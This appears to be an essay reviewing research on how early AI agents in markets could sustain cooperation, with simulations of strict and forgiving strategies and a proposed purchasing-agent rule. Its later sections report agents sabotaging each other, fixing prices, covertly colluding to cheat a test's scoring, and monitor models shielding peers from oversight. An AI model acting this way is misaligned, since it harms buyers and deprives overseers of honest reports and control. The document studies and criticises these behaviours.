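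In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control, random selection, on an arithmetic task. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered questions, and rewritten copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those of bankrupt agents. In a market with fines for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When the agents to remove and the agents to copy were chosen at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That increase was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it was about half as large as the increase in the market with fines. A developer who sees agents become more cooperative over generations therefore can't attribute the change to selection without running this kind of control.

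Results from the donor game don't support the idea that strict strategies must come first. Vallinder and Hughes print three of Claude's strategies from the first generation and three from the last. All three early strategies give at least 10% of their resources to any recipient, however stingy. The late ones generally give at least 20%, and one of them opens with 62% and still gives 25% to a recipient that gave nothing in the previous round. Claude's agents became more forgiving without first going through a strict phase, while still giving more to generous recipients. But they never had to displace a population of defectors, since even the failed runs began with donations of almost half.

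Every society in this experiment ran on a single model, so the experiment can't show whether having one model there first helps another cooperate later. Huynh and colleagues mixed models in their group game, running 1,500 games that covered every pair of models in all five possible splits of six seats. But the two models always started at the same time, so these games don't test order of arrival either.

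### Altruistic and selfish starts

In the donor game, first-generation generosity varied by chance. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues deliberately varied the starting attitude in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (first posted in 2025, published in 2026). Their agents fish in a shared lake. Each round, an agent decides how hard to fish and whether to give up some of its own payoff to punish another, sees how a few others have fared, and votes on a common rule. The agents aren't given a table of payoffs and have to learn from what happens.

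Altruistic agents start with a norm such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones with a norm such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Mixed societies contain both. The fish grow back three times as fast in the rich environment as in the scarce one. A society survives until the fish stock collapses or an agent starves, and each run lasts at most 50 rounds.

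In the scarce environment, societies of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o agents lasted longer when they started altruistic. Societies of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting attitude. In the rich environment, smaller models often did better when they started selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o societies lasted about 30 rounds however they started. DeepSeek-R1 societies often reached the 50-round limit, especially when they started selfish.

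The table shows how much of the variation in survival time each factor accounts for, across seven models and ten runs per condition.

| Factor | Scarce environment | Rich environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6% | 28% |
| Starting attitude | 2% | 2% |
| Particular combinations of the two | 11% | 4% |

The starting attitude had little effect by itself. In the scarce environment it mattered mainly in combination with the model, as the contrast between larger and smaller models suggests. It also had little effect on the norms that agents held at the end, which differed far more between models than between altruistic and selfish starts.

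How the agents learned also affected how long their societies survived. Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with three of the models, removing voting, information about other agents' success, or both. Societies that only voted survived 27 rounds on average, those that only learned from successful peers survived 18, and those that did neither survived 16. The average over all versions was 21, which implies about 23 for societies that did both. Voting alone worked especially well when agents started out selfish, with societies surviving 38 rounds. Agents that imitate whoever is richest at the moment may copy overfishing before its harm appears, and operators who copy last month's most profitable agent run the same risk.

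Punishment helped maintain cooperation in a version with simple rule-following agents. Switching it off after 15 rounds made the stock collapse faster, so in this model punishment resembles a keystone norm.

However, "altruistic" and "selfish" here describe how much an agent wants to catch, not how it responds to a defector. Either kind of agent could punish every offence or ignore them all. The experiment therefore tests whether a society's initial attitude lasts, but it doesn't test whether strict agents must come before forgiving ones.

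### Defecting against strangers

In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behavior based on its own rewards, without advice from predecessors. Russell, Leung and Turrini (*Defection at First Sight*, 2026) simulated 20 such learners playing the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. After every round, each agent can stay with its partner or leave. If either leaves, both get a random new partner from those available. An agent knows nothing about a new partner's past.

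The agents use Q-learning. For each situation and each possible action, an agent keeps an estimate Q of the points it will earn from then until the end of the episode, which lasts 20 rounds. If it actually earns G, it updates the estimate to

Q + 0.05(G − Q).

The agent then chooses actions with higher estimates more often. If one action's estimate is one point higher than the other's, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. An agent can treat its first round with a new partner differently from all later rounds with that partner.

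Within 100 episodes, most agents learned to defect against strangers and never stopped. Their behaviour towards partners they had already met went through several further stages.

| Episodes | Behaviour after the first round with a partner |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | A slight shift towards defection, with frequent changes of partner |
| 100 to 10,000 | More defection, but some agents begin to leave only defectors |
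| 10,000 to 100,000 | Leaving defectors and staying with cooperators becomes the main rule |
| 100,000 to 1 million | ALLC and TFT displace ALLD |
| After 1 million | Cooperation stabilises, with mutual cooperation in about 75% of games |

Russell and colleagues call the opening defection a hazing period. It prevents agents from exploiting one partner after another. If strangers cooperated immediately, an agent could defect, leave and defect against the next stranger, earning 5 points every time.

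Now suppose everyone defects in the first round with a new partner and cooperates afterwards. An agent in an established pair earns 3 points a round. If it defects, it earns 5, loses its partner and gets only 1 in the first round with the next one. Its total over the two rounds is 6 points, the same as if it had kept cooperating. One opening round of defection therefore cancels the gain from defecting on an established partner, and two would turn it into a loss of 2 points. In the simulation, leaving is probably riskier than in this example, because cooperators stay together and the agents looking for a new partner are disproportionately defectors.

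Unlike TFT, these agents defect against every stranger during the hazing period, as suspicious tit for tat does. If both partners played TFT from the second round on, they would keep defecting until one of them cooperated by chance. Cooperation starts reliably only if at least one partner forgives the initial defection and cooperates, which explains why the final population needs ALLC as well as TFT.

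Every new pair of agents therefore has to start strictly, so strictness never becomes unnecessary. In the 1992 simulation, by contrast, TFT disappeared once it had displaced the defectors. The strict start lowers scores only slightly if partners stay together, since two agents that cooperate from the second round on each earn 58 points in an episode instead of 60. But about a quarter of the agents changed partners after each round, so first meetings can account for most of the missing cooperation.

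Agents cooperated less when they had more freedom to vary their opening. When they could also treat the second round differently, they learned to defect in the first two rounds, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes.

The agents needed the freedom to leave a partner in order to learn to cooperate. When the simulation paired them at random in every round, they quickly learned to defect. It is less clear that they had to learn hazing before they could learn reciprocity. Russell and colleagues suggest that a settled first move made the value of later moves easier to estimate, but they never tested this by forcing agents to cooperate with strangers.

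Information about strangers can make an opening phase of defection unnecessary. In earlier experiments by two of the same researchers, agents could see a new partner's previous move, and they learned to reciprocate and to leave defectors without going through this phase. A shared record of past deals might have the same effect in a market.

### How forgiving learners pull others out of defection

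Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, found that agents can escape mutual defection without being able to leave a partner. They usually simulated 50 learners whose strategies give a probability of cooperating after each combination of both players' last moves. In every training step, the agents form pairs and each pair plays a repeated game. Each agent then shifts its probabilities in the direction that would raise its own long-run payoff against that partner:

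new strategy = old strategy + η × (slope of own payoff).

The learning rate η sets the step size. In one condition, an agent trains with the same partner throughout, and in the other it gets a random new partner after each step.

Agents with a fixed partner learned to defect almost at once and kept defecting. With random partners, the population also moved at first towards always defecting (ALLD). Many agents became extortionate: they punished defectors but sometimes defected against cooperators too. After tens of thousands of steps the trend reversed, and by step 100,000 most agents had moved towards forgiving, cooperative strategies.

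Merrill and McAvoy attribute the reversal to forgiving agents. Two extortionate agents push each other towards ALLD, because each learns to defect in response to the other's exploitation. The same tends to happen when an extortionate agent meets a TFT player, since the TFT player is also learning. A forgiving partner keeps cooperating after some defections, which lets an extortionate agent learn that cooperating more would raise its own payoff. The forgiveness must be conditional, because a learner would defect against pure ALLC, like the adaptive defector in the earlier calculation.

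Random pairing spreads this influence across many partners. If two agents train only with each other and fall into mutual defection, neither has anyone to learn a better response from. When partners change, a defector sooner or later meets a forgiving agent, and the forgiving agent doesn't face the same exploiter at every step.

This result differs from that of Russell and colleagues, whose randomly matched agents ended in defection, but random matching worked differently in the two studies. Russell and colleagues gave agents a new partner after every round, so no agent could reward or punish another. Merrill and McAvoy let each pair play a whole repeated game before changing partners. Meeting many different partners may therefore help AI agents cooperate, but only if each relationship lasts long enough for reciprocity to work.

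The result also depends on several other conditions:

- **Population size.** Very small populations usually ended in defection. Cooperation became consistent from about ten agents and more reliable in larger populations.
- **Initial variety.** The population needs some forgiving strategies, but the most varied starting populations did worst. They contained many agents that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected, and such agents learn very slowly because small changes hardly affect their payoffs.
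- **The form of the strategy.** When small neural networks produced the probabilities, cooperation was reliable from a varied start but often failed from a more uniform one. A small change inside a network can change its behaviour abruptly, so useful variety can vanish early in training.

The evidence that random pairing helps is good, since it raised average payoffs in all four games that Merrill and McAvoy tested, including one in which mutual defection damages the environment. The evidence that forgiveness is the cause is weaker. It comes from following the strategies through a simulation, and no run removed the forgiving agents the way the norm knockouts removed shunning or simple standing. Merrill and McAvoy leave deliberately introducing forgiving agents to future work.

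### Changing an agent instead of replacing it

Under selection, a strategy has to survive until conditions suit it, or someone has to reintroduce it, as happened with the more forgiving strategies in Grim's version of the 1992 simulation. Agents that learn can take up a strategy later without anyone reintroducing it. The same 20 agents that defected against almost everyone early in training later formed lasting cooperative pairs.

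Learning also removes the usual barrier to invasion. A forgiving agent among defectors still earns less than they do, but its low score doesn't eliminate it, and it can change how its partners behave. So Merrill and McAvoy's population recovered from defection without a period in which strict retaliators were most common.

This protection lasts only as long as nobody replaces agents that earn little. In a real market, agents might learn while their operators drop the least profitable ones, as in the donor game, where half the agents leave after each generation. A forgiving agent would then have to change its partners' behaviour before its operator dropped it.

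A learning agent can also stop using a useful response even when no agent is removed from the population. An agent that almost never cooperates learns little about the payoff from cooperating, so it may keep defecting even after its partners would reciprocate. Occasionally trying other actions prevents this, much as mutation brings back lost strategies. Q-learners do this by sometimes choosing the action with the lower estimated value.

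A more serious limit is that this learning is slow. In the hazing simulation, ALLC and TFT displaced ALLD only after 100,000 episodes, or 2 million rounds. An agent that made one deal a minute would need almost four years to play that many. Agents are therefore more likely to learn this way in simulated training than on the market, and the first customers would meet agents that had already finished their strict phase or had stopped partway through it.

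Language models can respond to new information within a conversation, which is much faster. But the fishing societies changed less than their opposite starting instructions might suggest, and the models that Huynh and colleagues tested mostly behaved the same way whatever their partners did. So an agent that can learn will not necessarily become forgiving at the right time.

A platform could also do the learning. In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, by Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, a reinforcement learner watches a sample of interactions among 100 agents and then chooses the norm by which everyone judges donors. It can choose a different norm at every step, so strict and forgiving norms can follow one another without any agent introducing them. The agents copy successful strategies, choosing among ALLC, ALLD and helping only those with a good reputation.

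With 1,000 observations per step, the learner matched its norm to the current mix of strategies and reached cooperation from many more starting mixes than with a single observation. But it could not establish cooperation in populations made up mostly of ALLC and ALLD. Both strategies ignore reputation, so ALLD earns more than ALLC under every norm, and changing the norm does not help until enough agents act on the reputations it assigns.

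## Norms for the first deployed agents

In most of the simulations, every agent has its own strategy and the population changes one agent at a time. Deployed agents would differ in ways relevant to entry order. Many would be copies of a few systems, and a developer could change all its copies at once. Customers would choose between products without seeing the agents' strategies, and platforms and courts would punish some of the cheating.

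### Copies, updates, customers and courts

Which agents enter first matters more when many of them are copies of the same model, because a company that supplies most of the first agents largely determines the starting mix of strategies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which copies of the company's Claude models behaved very similarly. In one, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time.

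Bad luck doesn't average out in such a market either. Suppose each company's agent has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it cheat. With a single supplier, the market has a 10% chance of starting out full of cheats. With ten independent suppliers of equal size, the chance that cheats make up more than half the market is about one in 7,000. (Real suppliers train on similar data, so their flaws would probably overlap.)

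Updates make the first agents less important, because a bad start can be fixed without waiting for selection to correct it. In the earlier example with 100 players, TFT needed nearly 80 years to take over from ALLD. A vendor could switch all its agents in a day, but its incentive to do so depends on its market share.

In the earlier worked example (b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds on average), suppose all agents defect and earn nothing. One vendor then switches all its agents to a cooperative strategy. The table shows how much of the market that vendor needs.

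| New strategy | Share at which the vendor's customers gain | Share at which they also out-earn the defectors |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 16.7% | 33% |
| ALLC | 33% | Never |

If a vendor with 20% of the market switched to GTFT, its customers would earn 0.8 points a match instead of nothing. But customers of the defecting agents would earn 2.4, and some of the vendor's customers might leave for a rival. With TFT, the vendor's customers would earn 3.2 points and customers of the defecting agents 0.6. A small vendor therefore has a commercial reason to start with the stricter TFT, while a large one can start with the more forgiving GTFT.

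An update to the agents can also destroy cooperation in a day. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing models typically treat artificial agents as independent, although real ones may act together for the company that owns them.

Customers' slowness to switch probably makes the first agents more important. A firm that has connected an agent to its accounts and suppliers won't replace it often, so an early product can keep its market share for years even if a rival's agent earns more.

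Enforcement makes the order of arrival matter less. Suppose a platform catches a share d of all defections and makes the defector give its partner the 3 points the partner lost. Defecting saves an agent 1 point but loses it 3d points on average, so once the platform catches more than a third of defections, every agent does better to cooperate, whoever arrived first. Anthropic notes that agents currently have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Their owners can go to court, but a $50 order is too small to sue over, so the first agents' norms matter most for breaches too small for anyone else to deal with.

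### Strict agents that relax later

One proposal is to release strict agents first and relax them once cheating has become rare. TFT has the lowest invasion barrier of the strategies compared here, and in the knockout experiments, the population needed shunning, a pioneer norm, only at the start. This plan is more practical for deployed agents than it was in the simulations, because the developer can update existing agents to be more forgiving instead of waiting for forgiving ones to appear and spread.

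The main objection is that strict agents punish accidents, which make up a larger share of breaches as cheats become rarer. Suppose honest agents fail to deliver 2% of the time and cheats never deliver. If 5% of the agents are cheats, honest agents cause a little over a quarter of all breaches. Once only 1% are cheats, honest agents cause about two thirds. A developer should therefore use the measured share of cheats to decide when to relax the agents' strictness. A fixed date could come too early, or so late that the agents have spent months punishing mostly honest partners.

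Agents may also see hostility where there is none. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end.

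These agents went far beyond tit-for-tat, which only withholds cooperation. A developer who wants strict agents has to specify that they may do no more than withhold cooperation, since a general instruction to be tough on cheats could lead to sabotage.

### Messages as a remedy for mistakes

Agents can avoid some of these feuds by explaining themselves. In the November 2026 experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, messages raised the rate at which the neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% (95% confidence interval 5–14%) to 22% (18–27%).

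Two games show how play differed with and without messages. In the game without messages, one agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated at different times, with one returning to cooperation just as the other defected. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In the game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

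Messages help only if they predict behaviour. The neutral and benevolent agents' messages carried about half a bit of information about the sender's next move (a full bit would settle a choice between two equally likely moves), while the deceptive agents' messages carried almost none. A classifier trained on the deceptive agents' private reasoning could not distinguish the promises they meant to keep from those they meant to break. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated them perfectly, but it was tested on only 25 sincere promises, and a trading partner would not have access to the activations.

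A partner can still count broken promises. Neutral agents broke about 1% of their promises, and deceptive agents broke 84%. Suppose these rates describe what the agents intended, 10% of moves flip by accident, as they did in the experiment, and 5% of agents are deceptive. The chance that a partner is deceptive is then about 27% after one broken promise, 73% after two in a row, and 95% after three. An agent would therefore usually be right to accept an excuse for the first broken promise, but not for the third in a row.

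The experiment used only one small model, so these rates may not carry over to stronger ones.

### Forgiving agents with protected partners

A second proposal is to start with forgiving agents and protect them from defectors. These agents would avoid most cycles of retaliation from the first day, and nobody would have to decide when to make stricter agents more forgiving. Even a handful of GTFT agents can spread among defectors if they interact with each other often enough, and agents that can leave a bad partner limit their losses. A platform could provide both conditions by verifying who operates each agent and letting agents choose whom they trade with.

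Some models may already favour models like themselves to a degree. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models act with consideration for other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for their own model family than for others. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* introduces CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that sustain cooperation, and points to related work in which signals of similarity could induce models to cooperate.

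Agents that run on the same model can follow different strategies. If agents cooperate more readily with any agent that runs on Claude, a cheater can exploit them by running on Claude too. To prevent this, the platform would have to verify each agent's record, which is harder than verifying which model it runs on.

Defectors can also escape a bad record by changing their names. In the worked example, a defector takes 3 points from a TFT agent before that agent stops cooperating, and an average of 12 from a GTFT agent over a match. A defector can profit by using one name after another unless the burden of getting each new name, measured in points, is greater than the gain from using it. Forgiving agents therefore need identity checks that are about four times as burdensome to get around. The checks also burden honest newcomers, but a newcomer that keeps its name goes through them only once.

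Forgiving agents would also have to judge excuses, and current models differ widely in how well they spot lies. Anthropic had agents choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so an agent could identify the liar by comparing them, but nobody told it that any source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An early market that relies on forgiveness would suit agents like Mythos 5 much better, but many customers would probably buy cheaper ones like the Sonnet models.

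### A reserve of strict agents

The market could also include a few strict agents among the forgiving ones from the start. In the worked example, a reserve of 6% TFT agents would be above the 5.6% barrier, so if defectors took over the rest of the market, recovery could begin without anyone designing or launching a new strict agent. A mixed population is also less exposed to a flaw that all copies of one agent share.

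Agents in the reserve give up little. With the noisy payoffs from the 1992 simulation, TFT agents that make up 6% of a population of GTFT (q = 1/3) earn about 1.4% less than the others. But customers who notice the gap would switch agents, and the reserve would shrink below the barrier while nobody needed it. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) calls enforcement a cooperation problem in itself, since the punisher usually bears the loss and everyone else benefits. Among AI agents, the designers can decide who bears that loss. A platform could, for example, charge strict agents lower fees.

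The more serious objection is that the reserve may punish the wrong people. If 60 strict agents are copies that read the same reputation record, an honest seller with one false entry loses 60 customers at once. Human enforcers would make different mistakes, and some would give the seller another chance. The sanctions can also protect a bad rule. As Centre for Human Progress notes, human societies have used the same sanctions both to sustain cooperation and to enforce harmful practices. A reserve of agents that punish any departure from common practice might, for instance, drive out a seller who cuts prices.

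This objection is much weaker if the strict agents can only refuse to trade with a seller themselves, and have no power to fine, blacklist or lock out anyone. A seller they refuse can still sell to the forgiving majority.

### Groups that include people

In many markets, the first agents will deal with people as well as with each other. Han and colleagues review experiments and models in which a few artificial agents with fixed behaviour changed what everyone else did. In some of the models, a small fraction of unconditional cooperators stabilised cooperation. Selection can't remove these agents because they keep cooperating however much they lose, which is why this result is compatible with the earlier finding that ALLC lets defectors spread. In the worked example, such an agent would lose 10 points in every match with a defector, and in a market its owner would have to cover those losses.

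*Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found much less influence in an experiment with groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and could contribute any number of them to a shared account. The account grew by half, and the four players split it equally. The bot contributed everything, nothing or the group's previous average, and the players were told that the fourth member was either a human or an AI.

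Neither the label nor the bot's strategy much changed how the 236 participants played. Contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and declined to about 30 to 40 in every condition. The study was precise enough to rule out an effect of the AI label larger than about four tokens, but it had less power to detect differences between the bot strategies. People's contributions depended mostly on what the group as a whole had contributed and on their own habits.

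A generous bot was therefore not enough to set a norm, even though it was there from the first round. But the players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had given what, even though a bot that gave everything earned each player 37.5 tokens more per round than one that gave nothing. The result is weak evidence about markets where each buyer knows which seller failed to deliver. Where people see only totals, it suggests that a developer shouldn't expect one well-behaved agent in a group of four to change how they act, and a strict agent couldn't single out a free rider.

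### When agents should not cooperate

In the games discussed so far, more cooperation meant a better result because only the players were affected. But AI agents act for other people and can cooperate at those people's expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods that each agent obtained at the same cost. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. This is successful cooperation in the game between the sellers, but it makes buyers pay more.

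Cooperation among agents can also work against their developers and users. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes such a case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents in an OpenAI test meant to keep them apart found a way to communicate, worked together to cheat the scoring, and in some cases gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group.

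It is unclear why they did so. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin offers three hypotheses: models trained to be agreeable may give in to pressure from other agents, models may have absorbed human examples of self-sacrifice, or some training may reward agents for reaching shared goals. None of these explanations requires the agents to care about one another.

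The same tendency could undermine the use of one AI system to monitor another. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports on research led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, who warns that oversight breaks down if a monitoring model protects its peer instead of reporting failures. Critics replied that the result may have had more to do with the experiment's setup. Cassel and colleagues likewise think consideration between models could support useful cooperation but could also help misaligned agents.

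A norm for early agents should cover both how they respond to a breach and which kinds of cooperation are prohibited, such as fixing prices or hiding another agent's failures from its owner.

### What developers' published rules say

Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which it also uses in training. The document distinguishes the parties whose instructions Claude should act on from everyone else it deals with. When Claude is buying, the seller's agent belongs to the second group. Claude should be courteous to that agent if the agent is courteous too, but it doesn't have to follow the agent's instructions and can become suspicious if the agent turns hostile. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests.

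This norm is conditional and starts with cooperation, as tit-for-tat (TFT) and generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) do. It can't be classed as strict or forgiving, because it doesn't specify how many breaches justify suspicion or how a partner can regain trust. It does limit retaliation, because an agent that has to stay honest can refuse a deal but can't lie in response to a lie.

OpenAI's rules concern authority more than reciprocity. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the October version of that year, sets up a chain of command for instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Text that arrives from elsewhere, such as a web page or the output of a tool, has no authority by default. A message from a seller's agent that arrives this way is information to consider, whatever the seller's record. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model filling in missing details on its own should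 carefully control its side effects in the real world, which would weigh against aggressive retaliation. These rules are neither strict nor forgiving in the sense used for TFT and GTFT, because they don't make the response depend on whether the partner cooperated. That choice falls to the developer or user. (OpenAI issued a newer version of the Model Spec in August 2026, so details may have changed.)

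Both companies therefore leave much of the norm open. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, except where a lack of firm commitments would give others an incentive to manipulate the model. Forgiveness fits that exception well, because a supplier that can talk an agent into overlooking any breach will put its effort into excuses. With a fixed rule, the supplier also knows the consequences of a breach in advance.

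### A rule for a purchasing agent

Suppose an agent buys parts for a small manufacturer. A normal order costs $1,000, and the agent pays $300 in advance. An honest supplier makes $100 in profit on the order. Honest suppliers fail to deliver 2% of the time.

Before trading with a new supplier, the agent checks its registered identity and places a $100 trial order, paid in advance. The agent cooperates first, as TFT does, but risks only $100. A supplier that keeps the money without delivering makes $90 more than it would by delivering, but loses a $100 profit on every normal order that would have followed. If the trial goes well, the agent moves to normal orders, with a $300 deposit. Keeping that deposit without delivering makes the supplier $200 more than delivering would, so delivering is more profitable in the long run if the supplier expects more than two further orders.

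After one breach, the agent asks what happened and places no new orders until the supplier delivers or returns the deposit. It then resumes normal orders, but pays nothing in advance for the next three. The agent forgives a breach only once the supplier has put it right, so it doesn't have to judge whether the supplier's excuse was true. It also tells its owner about every breach, even one it has forgiven.

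The agent stops buying from a supplier after a third breach within 20 orders, or as soon as the supplier refuses to fix a breach. Over 20 orders, the three-breach limit removes about 0.7% of honest suppliers and about 90% of suppliers that fail a quarter of the time. Dropping suppliers after one breach would remove a third of the honest ones over the same period. If cheating is common when the market opens, the developer can set the limit at two, which removes about 6% of honest suppliers, and raise it to three once cheating is rare.

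The agent only withdraws its own business. It doesn't organise a boycott with other buyers' agents or interfere with the supplier's systems. The agent's owner receives the record of all three breaches and can overrule the decision, for example if a flood closed the supplier's factory for a month. Otherwise, the supplier can apply again after six months, starting with another $100 order.
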